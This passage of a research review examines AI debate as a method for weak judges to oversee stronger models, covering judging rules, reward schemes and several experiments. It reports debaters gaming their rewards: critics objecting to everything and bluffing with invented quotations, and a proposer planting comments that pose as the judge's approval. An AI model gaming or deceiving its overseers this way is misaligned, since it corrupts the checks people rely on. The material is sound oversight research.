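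Demski's example is a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, before a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. The debaters could halve the list repeatedly, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. A judge who distrusts them would see many subtotals that he can't check and one small sum that he can, so he would learn little about the whole list.

Trusting them doesn't help either. If the debaters must give different answers, the first to speak can choose the true one and leave the other to defend a false one. A judge who knows this will believe the first speaker and pay little attention to the second speaker's objections.

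Demski also considered a stricter rule, under which the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. The judge relies on his honest opinion only if neither debater says anything recognisably false. Demski thought this was a good rule until he found a way to beat it, which he described in a comic dialogue.

The first AI says that the sum of the list is 92. The second asks for evidence, and the first answers that it has no incentive to give any. The second says that the sum is 91, with 50 in the first half of the list and 41 in the second. The first calls this a lie but refuses to say where the mistake is. The judge can't check either half, so he can't recognise anything as false. He relies on his opinion and sides with the first AI, which he expects to be honest. The first AI wins without justifying its answer, and it could have won the same way if the sum were 91.

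The rule even discourages explanation, since each subtotal is another statement that might be false. In the debate about primes, Alice couldn't avoid refutation by withholding subtotals, because the rules required her to split her total. The effect of a default verdict therefore depends on the burdens of production that come with it.

Demski suggested hiding from the judge which debater answered first, though he thought the debaters might find ways to reveal it. Another researcher proposed asking only yes-or-no questions and assigning the sides in advance, and Demski agreed that this would greatly reduce his objections to honest judging. But many good answers begin with "it depends" or reject an assumption in the question, and a debater who must argue for "yes" can't give them.

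### Counting the rounds that remain

Paul Christiano replied to Demski with a rule in which what the judge infers from silence depends on how many rounds remain. If none remain, the judge makes his best guess from what the debaters have said. If N + 1 rounds remain and nobody challenges anything, he assumes that each debater could have defended all its statements in a debate of N rounds.

Suppose the list has 1,024 numbers. Nine halvings leave two numbers, which the judge can add himself. If a debater states a total with plenty of rounds left and its opponent doesn't object, the judge has good reason to believe the total. With only three rounds left, a challenge could only narrow the dispute to a block of 128 numbers. A false total could survive that, so the judge should conclude much less from the opponent's silence.

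This also reduces the reward for saving an objection until the last turn. The other debater has no time to respond, so the lack of a response isn't evidence for the objection. In the case of the AI that refused to justify its answer of 92, Christiano said that a debater who justifies its answer should beat one who neither justifies its own nor challenges the other's.

Demski worried that a debater might argue in a circle too large for the debate to expose. Christiano answered that the judge would still be unsure of the last statement in the debate, and that this uncertainty should carry back up to the conclusion.

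Christiano conceded that the assumption behind his rule is false early in training, when debaters miss challenges they could have won. Even after training, silence shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He said more research was needed on how much a judge can infer when two rival answers could both survive N rounds. The rule works best when an opponent can find the false half of a claim at every step. If the argument is obfuscated, more rounds do not help the opponent find the flaw.

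### Staying at 50-50

Samuel Bowman, who was working on debate with colleagues at New York University and Anthropic, wanted judges to draw no conclusion from silence. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he asks the judge to stay at 50-50 unless the debaters have given a fully satisfactory reason to choose an answer. Even if one debater has been clearer and more cooperative, and has answered every point the other made, the judge should remain undecided if that debater's case still has gaps. Bowman accepts that many debates will then end without an answer, as long as the answers judges do give are right.

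A judge who insists on a complete argument could in theory do without an opponent. Bowman keeps the opponent anyway, because people aren't reliable enough to notice every flaw on their own.

This is the safest of the defaults so far, but it wastes information when a debater's silence is evidence. In the one-pixel game, a judge who believed only what he had seen would have at most two pixels as evidence. Bowman says that his approach fails when even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge, for example because it has to cover an exponential number of cases. The 2018 proposal was meant to handle such questions too, and it can do so only because the judge draws conclusions from what the debaters leave unchallenged.

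*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much positive evidence is enough to accept a claim. The setting is closer to consultancy than to debate, because a person questions only one model. He runs a series of checks and rejects the claim as soon as one fails. He accepts it if enough checks succeed, and rejects it by default if the rounds run out first.

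Each check needs a known chance of exposing a false claim, regardless of the model's output. Suppose the claim is that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, he has at least a 1/J chance of catching a conflict if there is one. He can therefore use 1/J as the value of d, which doesn't depend on an opponent's skill or motives.

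More checks make false claims less likely to pass, but they also give a tired or careless person more chances to reject a true one. Suppose that, allowing for such mistakes, a false claim passes each check 55% of the time and a true claim 95% of the time. If the checks are independent, 5% of false claims and 77% of true ones pass five checks. With ten checks, 0.25% of false claims and 60% of true ones pass.

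Rejecting a claim by default doesn't establish the opposite. If the organiser runs out of time, he shouldn't announce that the schedule has a conflict.

### Rewarding justified ignorance

Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to say when a question was too hard. They would instruct the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Without the second condition, a debater could avoid any question by saying that nobody knows. Alice, for instance, might justify her ignorance by arguing that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To rebut her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets.

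For a clearer test, suppose the debaters are arguing about who wins a long board game with perfect play, and they can show up to 100 moves. Alice admits that the game will take too long to settle. They then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that they could reach an answer. If he doesn't, Alice has justified her admission.

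Irving and colleagues also illustrate this with small game trees that end in numbers. Max wants a high number and Min wants a low one. They debate whether Min can keep the result to 4 or less, but they may play only one move each.

- In one tree, some lines of play continue to a third move, but Min doesn't need them. Min can steer the game to an ending worth 4 or 2 within two moves, which proves that the answer is yes. A claim of ignorance would fail.
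- In another tree, Max can make an opening move that leaves Min two options. Min can end the game at 10, or continue to a third move. With perfect play the result is 5, so the correct answer is no, but two moves aren't enough to show it. Max can stop there and plead ignorance. Min can't refute this, because the only ending within reach is worth 10.

To admit ignorance is to claim that no argument we have time for would settle the question. This is a universal claim, so one argument that does settle the question is a counterexample. If Alice says that nobody can tell whether the program has a bug, Bob can refute her by naming an input that breaks it. If Bob says it, Alice can refute him with a short proof that the program is correct.

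The counterexample still has to be easy to find. If Bob doesn't know which input breaks the program, Alice's admission of ignorance will stand, as it should, because the debate can't settle the question. Debaters could learn to plead ignorance about everything, but developers would notice because debate would become useless. Irving and colleagues point out that it is harder to detect the opposite mistake, where a debater answers confidently when it should have admitted ignorance, and its opponent may be unable to win by saying so.

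One suggested warning sign is a judge who keeps changing his mind. Developers can measure this by asking for his opinion after each statement. If it is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question, and returning no answer is safer than reporting the answer of whichever side spoke last.

### What a draw should pay

A judge can decline to answer the question, but a training system still has to give each debater a reward, even if it is zero. Splitting the reward equally keeps the game zero-sum in effect, because one side can gain only at the other's expense. Penalising both debaters for an inconclusive debate would discourage stalling, but the game would no longer be zero-sum.

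Kovařík argues against this in a passage that Demski quotes in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's answer, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% and carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater should speak up if confusion leads to a draw, but does better to keep quiet if it means that both debaters lose. The penalty would teach debaters to hide the flaws that judges most need to hear about, and judges could no longer take a debater's silence as evidence that it had found no flaw.

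Rewarding both debaters for being honest has a similar problem. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody has a definition of honesty that a training system could apply, so the debaters might collude by telling lies that fit together.

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of debaters whose interests partly coincide. Each wants true beliefs but dislikes changing their mind. With three propositions there are eight possible positions, and the argument "p, therefore q" rules out the two in which p is true and q is false. Positions that no argument has ruled out are called "tenable". Some debaters choose arguments that never force anybody to change a belief, or refuse to argue at all, and a debate can deadlock with several positions still tenable. Making the debaters care more about truth sometimes makes the group's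 beliefs less accurate. The model has no judge, so it is only indirect evidence about AI debate, but it supports Kovařík's worry that shared interests can protect false claims.

Demski nevertheless proposed a scoring system that isn't zero-sum. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one, assuming that nothing will defeat the new statement. A debater who makes a successful objection, which Demski calls a "defeater", gains 1 point, and the other debater loses 2. A debater who concedes gets no points for that turn. The debate may end at random after any turn.

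In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first AI recommends buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and recommends bringing donuts to work instead. The judge agrees, so the first AI loses 2 points and the second gains 1. The first AI then says that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's health-conscious colleagues would eat few of the donuts. The judge agrees again and the second AI concedes, leaving each with a total of −1.

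The penalty is larger than the reward so that a beaten debater will concede. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the debate ends after any turn, and that an honest opponent will refute any dishonest reply if the debate continues. With a penalty of 1, a dishonest reply earns 1 point and loses it again 90% of the time, for an average gain of 0.1, so it is always worth replying in case the debate ends there. With a penalty of 2, the same reply loses 0.8 on average.

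This works only if the opponent refutes more than half of such replies. Demski assumes that every bad argument, including a bad defeater, has a defeater, but the debaters also have to find it. The scoring therefore depends on d, as does the way the judge interprets silence.

Rohin Shah, who later worked on the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, raised several objections in the comments:

- The judge could say "I don't know", with the reward split or withheld. He would then accept an answer only if he could check it, and wouldn't need a new scoring system to protect him from unsupported claims. Demski replied that people are easier to mislead than this assumes. Somebody choosing a travel route might approve any route described as "peaceful" without checking its length.
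- A losing debater in a zero-sum game may keep arguing, but this doesn't mean it will win. If honest arguments eventually leave the liar with no reply, honesty is still the best strategy.
- Demski's penalty could silence the honest debater. The first AI might say something false, and the second might concede because it fears losing 2 points to a dishonest reply.
- If every argument has a convincing defeater, including every honest one, no scoring system can single out honesty. The debaters would have nothing in the game to tell them which arguments were honest.

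The last objection seems decisive, and Demski largely accepted it, adding a note to his essay that conceded he had little argument for preferring a game that isn't zero-sum. He still hoped that honest defeaters would be easier to find than dishonest ones, at least during training, which is close to the central claim of debate.

A zero-sum debate can use graded scores instead of only wins and losses. If only winning matters, a debater who is behind will gamble. Suppose it can accept a score of −0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, or try a misleading argument that has a 20% chance of scoring 0.5 and otherwise scores −0.8. If any positive score counts as a win, the gamble raises its chance of winning from zero to 20%. If the reward is the score itself, the gamble lowers its average reward from −0.2 to −0.54. Irving and colleagues suggested scores of this kind, with one debater's score the negative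 of the other's, but the judge then has to assign a score as well as pick a winner.

Kenton and colleagues used graded rewards in 2026. Their AI judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate, so if six favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In one version, they told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. But the critic earns nothing from verdicts that accept a correct solution, so its instructions conflict with its reward. Ethan Elasky made a similar point in May 2026, saying that concessions don't make sense in this format unless debaters get some reward for them.

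A critic trained on such rewards has little reason to stay silent, so the judge can't learn much from whether it objects and has to examine the objection itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that critics help only when the judge treats what they say as claims to verify.

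## What judges did in experiments when no refutation settled the matter

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, bases this conclusion on 976 problems from coding competitions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged whether the proposer's answer was right. The critic was free to agree with the proposer. The researchers compared these debates with consultancy, which has no critic.

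| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
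| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

The gain is in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns show each error as a share of all verdicts, first after consultancy and then after debate.

Debate helped the first three pairs and made no detectable difference to the other two. In the first three, the share of verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. About a quarter of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, which implies that its judge accepted roughly 60% of the wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate.

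The programming results also show what judges do without a refutation, since a correct program has no failing input for a critic to find. The Qwen3.5-35B judge rejected only about 5% of the correct programs in either format. The prompt had told judges to lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

### Counterexamples that judges checked or ignored

One of the programming problems is to build a tree with a given number of points. Each point's count includes itself and every point below it, and the counts must add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, because the top point has a count of 3 and the two points below it have a count of 1 each. The proposer's program was written as if a total of 3 were possible.

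Without a critic, the Qwen judge checked the sample inputs and one trivial case, marked them all correct and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then worked out what the program would do with three points and a total of 3, an input neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge received an equally good counterexample to another program and rejected it. The program printed 4 for the input 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic named this input, although it misreported the program's output as 0. The judge answered that the program had a special case for 0 and printed 1. The program had no such special case, but the judge gave its verdict with 99% confidence.

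Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a judge who checks and a critic that is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. To measure how often judges checked, they had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in at least 88% of these cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 67% to 53%. The critic seems to have made the weaker judges check less. No person reviewed a sample of Claude's ratings, but a fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be an artefact.

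In both pairs that gained nothing, the critic was also no better than the judge. Because the two conditions failed together, the experiment, which had only five pairs, can't show which matters more. A further test supports the condition about the critic. When the 122B model replaced the 35B model as judge of the same debates, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge needed less help.

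Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only that statement reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the whole debate. On the programming problems, giving the judge more text by adding a second consultant, which defended its own answer, did not raise performance to the level of debate.

### How judges went wrong

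Judges who accepted a wrong answer to a grid puzzle had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it, instead of testing the rule itself. In one puzzle, the consultant claimed that the output was four copies of the input, some mirrored. The judge confirmed the rows the consultant had listed and approved a grid with 165 wrong cells. One of the puzzle's worked examples contradicted the rule, but the judge never looked at it.

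In a debate about the same puzzle, the critic objected that the answer contained the input twice, then dropped the objection. The judge returned to it, found that the output contained the input only once in each of the five worked examples, and rejected the answer. A judge who treated dropped arguments as conceded would have reached the wrong verdict.

When the weaker judges accepted a wrong answer on the programming problems, it was mostly because they repeated a debater's claim as though they had checked it. Judges who rejected a correct answer usually did plenty of work, but they used it to build a mistaken argument against the answer.

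Consultancy made judges more willing to accept the proposer's answer, right or wrong, because a good explanation can make even an incorrect rule look correct. On the grid puzzles, Opus 4.5 rejected right answers in 21.0% of all verdicts when it saw the answer alone and in 2.5% after it heard the proposer's defence, but its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

Critics made mistakes too. In a problem about a tournament, the proposer's program was right, but the critic traced it step by step, skipped a line that updates a counter, and claimed that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same faulty steps. Objections to correct answers made up 3.0% to 10.7% of critics' decisions on programs and 0.8% to 1.7% on grids. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic can easily make a false account of what a program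 does plausible to a judge who cannot run it, whereas several worked examples would expose a false claim about a grid.

### What happened when the rules demanded a failing input

The judges' prompt for the programming problems imposed a burden of production. To reject a program, the judge needed a specific failing input and had to trace the wrong output. The judge was also told to work through an example before deciding and to treat the proposer's defence as biased.

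The instruction was meant to stop unsupported rejections, but it apparently encouraged the judge to make up the support. In some debates, both debaters correctly said that the program was right, and the judge overruled them with a counterexample it had invented. In one case, it claimed that the program corrupted the data by writing to position −1 of a list, which in Python means the last item. The line just before that write prevents this. The judge then traced the program twice on the same input and got two different outputs, both wrong.

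Elasky and colleagues reran the judging with a simpler prompt that left out these instructions and the advice to favour "correct". The 35B judge's score rose from 69.2 to 77.4 after consultancy, but only from 83.3 to 84.7 after debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3, and they regard the smaller figure as more reliable. With the simpler prompt, the gpt-oss judge's score after debate fell from 78.7 to 73.2. Part of that fall may be due to formatting, since 13% of its verdicts after debates were no longer in a readable format.

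The researchers removed all the instructions at once, so the results don't show what effect the demand for a failing input had by itself. They do suggest that such a demand is safest when the judge can run the program, because a judge that has to imagine the output can wrongly imagine a failure.

A failing input also counts against a program only if the standard for failure is correct. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, judges wrongly endorsed answers far more often after debate (a 90% false-positive rate) than when they saw the answer alone (30%). The researchers traced this to faults in the problems and their tests. In one problem, the instructions specified a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that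 returned ten, and the judge approved, but both programs failed the test. An automated review found at least one fault in 57% of the 1,140 problems.

### Critics that learned to object to everything

The critics in these experiments had no training in debate. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a smaller training experiment from July 2026. In that experiment, copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debated competition mathematics before a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer gave a solution, the critic responded, the proposer replied, and the critic gave the final response.

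The critic learned to condemn solutions harshly, calling them incomplete or insufficient without identifying a real error. It also learned to say at first that a solution looked right and then attack it in the final turn. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

Even so, the proposer's solutions kept getting more accurate. Suppose a judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It misjudges most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still four times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, so training favours correctness. The results come from a single random seed, so it is hard to know how often training would turn out this way.

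Letting the critic speak last probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the main version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic also spoke last, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Their critics had at most 150 words, their problems were harder for the model, and their judge was stronger, and any of these differences could matter.

### The judging rule in the Google DeepMind experiment

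Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide only whether the proposer's final answer was correct, to ignore persuasive language, and to remember that the critic had instructions to find flaws even in a correct solution. The judge was to count a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, which puts a burden of production on the proposer. The prompt had no rule for cases where the judge was still unsure. The judge had to name a winner, and the closest it could come to a draw was a split among its eight votes. In preliminary runs that allowed draws, debate did no better than training without a critic.

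Without a critic, the proposer began to insert comments that declared its solution sound, written as if by the judge or an imaginary opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500.

One of these solutions was to a problem about a boss who puts nine numbered letters on a pile, in order, during the day. A secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first, which gave 128 orders. There was no critic, and the judge called the reasoning sound. But if letters 2 and 5 are on the pile at lunch, letter 9 may arrive after the secretary has typed 5, which gives the order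 5, 9, 2. The proposer's count omits this order, which is enough to refute it. The right answer is 704.

In a debate about another problem, a critic did find the decisive flaw. The proposer claimed to have found the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. This is partly an existential claim, because some choice of numbers must produce that value. Trying numbers one at a time couldn't refute it, so the critic argued that certain ratios of the numbers would have to be the three roots of a cubic equation, which has only one real root for the proposer's value. The judge checked the argument and ruled against the proposer.

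Most of the trained critic's objections were less impressive. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, or quibbled about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it hardly ever did.

When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic began to bluff. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable again, even though the proposer used its reply to write in capital letters and make accusations. Replies didn't help the normal judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding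 that rebuttals added little. This suggests that rebuttals matter mainly when the judge can't check an objection alone.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics with the true answers, to find out what limited them. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic to learn from. The judging rule may also have contributed. A faulty solution can still end in the right answer, so finding a bad step doesn't settle the verdict, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

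### What judges already believed

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose questions on which people already hold strong opinions, unlike mathematics problems, which have right answers that a judge could work out. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge 121 factual claims about the disease. They also had AI judges assess claims about the climate. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false, over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the consultancy version, a single copy argued for one side, which was right half the time.

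| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate, because a wrong consultant could talk them out of a right answer. When they started out right and the consultant argued the opposite, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. For the sceptics, the advantage of debate over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

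Judges' prior beliefs still strongly influenced their answers after a debate. Among judges who started with a wrong answer, 61.5% of those with little confidence in it switched to the right one, compared with only 33.3% of those who were confident. Judges remained overconfident in both formats, though less so after debate.

The debaters' tactics may explain why stubborn judges could keep their views. Two AI models classified the arguments and agreed that debaters had offered conflicting evidence on 67% of the claims, but had exposed an inconsistency or fallacy on only 7% or 8%. Judges mostly had to weigh one set of studies against another, and confident judges could keep weighing them as they had before.

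Many of the claims also couldn't be refuted by a single counterexample. One was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. A single excellent cloth mask wouldn't disprove this, because the claim is about masks in general. Rahman and colleagues grouped their results by the judges' beliefs and confidence, so the reported data can't show whether debate worked better on claims that a single counterexample could refute.

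AI judges that role-played the human participants, with matching backgrounds and beliefs, reached 78.5% accuracy after debate when the debaters knew whom they were addressing. GPT-4o without such a role reached 69.8%, about the same as the human participants. It is unclear why a role that includes opinions should make a judge more accurate.

### Who spoke last

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* uses questions without a known right answer. One is whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models debated 145 such questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. It had to decide which side made the more convincing case and which position was right.

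When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of debates in five of the six model pairings. Having the last word is an obvious advantage, and Elasky and colleagues removed it by having both debaters speak at once.

Another possible explanation is that some second speakers won because they had the position that AI models, perhaps including the judge, tend to favour anyway. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it, and often switched sides to agree with this judge. The second speaker took the remaining side. But the real judge didn't play the character described and had instructions to be objective.

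The judge seems to have favoured certain positions. When different models debated the same question many times, it chose the same position about 85% of the time. The researchers think its prior beliefs played a substantial role. But one position may also have had better arguments, and without right answers there is no way to distinguish between these explanations.

Debaters won more often when they defended what they had previously said they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the debaters' beliefs, it rated the arguments that went against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The higher win rate apparently did not come from better arguments, at least as GPT-5 judged them.

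### Whose standards decide

If a judge's standards decide such disputes, a designer can at least state those standards openly. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, built a system for topics on which better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. Several AI agents argue from different theories of knowledge, and an adjudicator scores the exchanges for logic and ethics. The user chooses the system of logic, the ethical system and the weight of each score. In their experiments, the adjudicator's values determined the overall course of the debates.

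The system's scoring formula can also act as a default verdict. Each agent tries to raise the strength of its thesis, which is the average strength of its n surviving claims multiplied by n/(n + 1). Four claims of strength 0.8 give 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64. Adding a claim of strength 0.7 lowers the average to 0.78 but raises the result to 0.78 × 5/6 = 0.65. An agent can therefore gain by adding a claim weaker than its others, as long as the claim survives, whereas the one-flaw rule of 2018 discourages this.

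A different rule limits this by requiring that no claim be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on. An opponent who discredits one piece of evidence therefore also weakens every claim that depends on it. This resembles a refutation, but it comes in degrees, and the adjudicator has to decide how much weaker the claims become.

### Earlier experiments with hidden passages

Before 2024, most experiments used reading comprehension. The debaters could see a long story, while the judge saw only the question, the possible answers and whatever the debaters quoted. In this setup, one genuine quotation is enough to prove "Somewhere in the story she admits it" and to refute "She never admits it".

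The first experiments, with human debaters and only one or two turns each, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) then found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported that debate worked with AI debaters, with human judges reaching up to 88% accuracy.

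Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too, so some of the benefit came from showing judges text they had not seen rather than from helping them reason. Zachary Kenton's team had earlier tested AI judges on mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They found smaller and less consistent gains where the debaters had no information hidden from the judge.

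### Results by logical form

None of the researchers in these experiments reported separate results for universal, existential and mixed claims. They sorted their data by task, model, the judge's beliefs or the moral principle at stake. In the mathematics training experiments, they sorted problems only by whether the final answer was right. Giovannelli and Kent label the parts of an argument as definitions, assumptions, evidence and so on, which doesn't separate claims by quantifier either.

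The closest substitute is the comparison between right and wrong programs in the work by Elasky and colleagues, since only the wrong ones have a failing input. Debate led one of three judges to accept fewer wrong programs and barely changed how that judge treated correct ones, as we would expect if critics help by producing counterexamples. But every claim in that comparison was "this program is correct", so the results don't show how judges would treat an existential claim, such as "this program has a bug", when its defender names no input. Comparing programs with grids doesn't help much either, because different models handled the two tasks.

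In pilot debates on mathematics, which Elasky and colleagues left out of their main results, one critic did pay attention to logical form. The problem was to find the largest possible value of a ratio over all sequences of a certain kind. The proposer's key step was the claim that no sequence gives a larger ratio than one that falls by equal amounts. The critic listed this step under the heading "Universally-quantified claims". A single better sequence would have refuted it, but the critic accepted it without a real test and went on to check the arithmetic. The final answer happened to be right.
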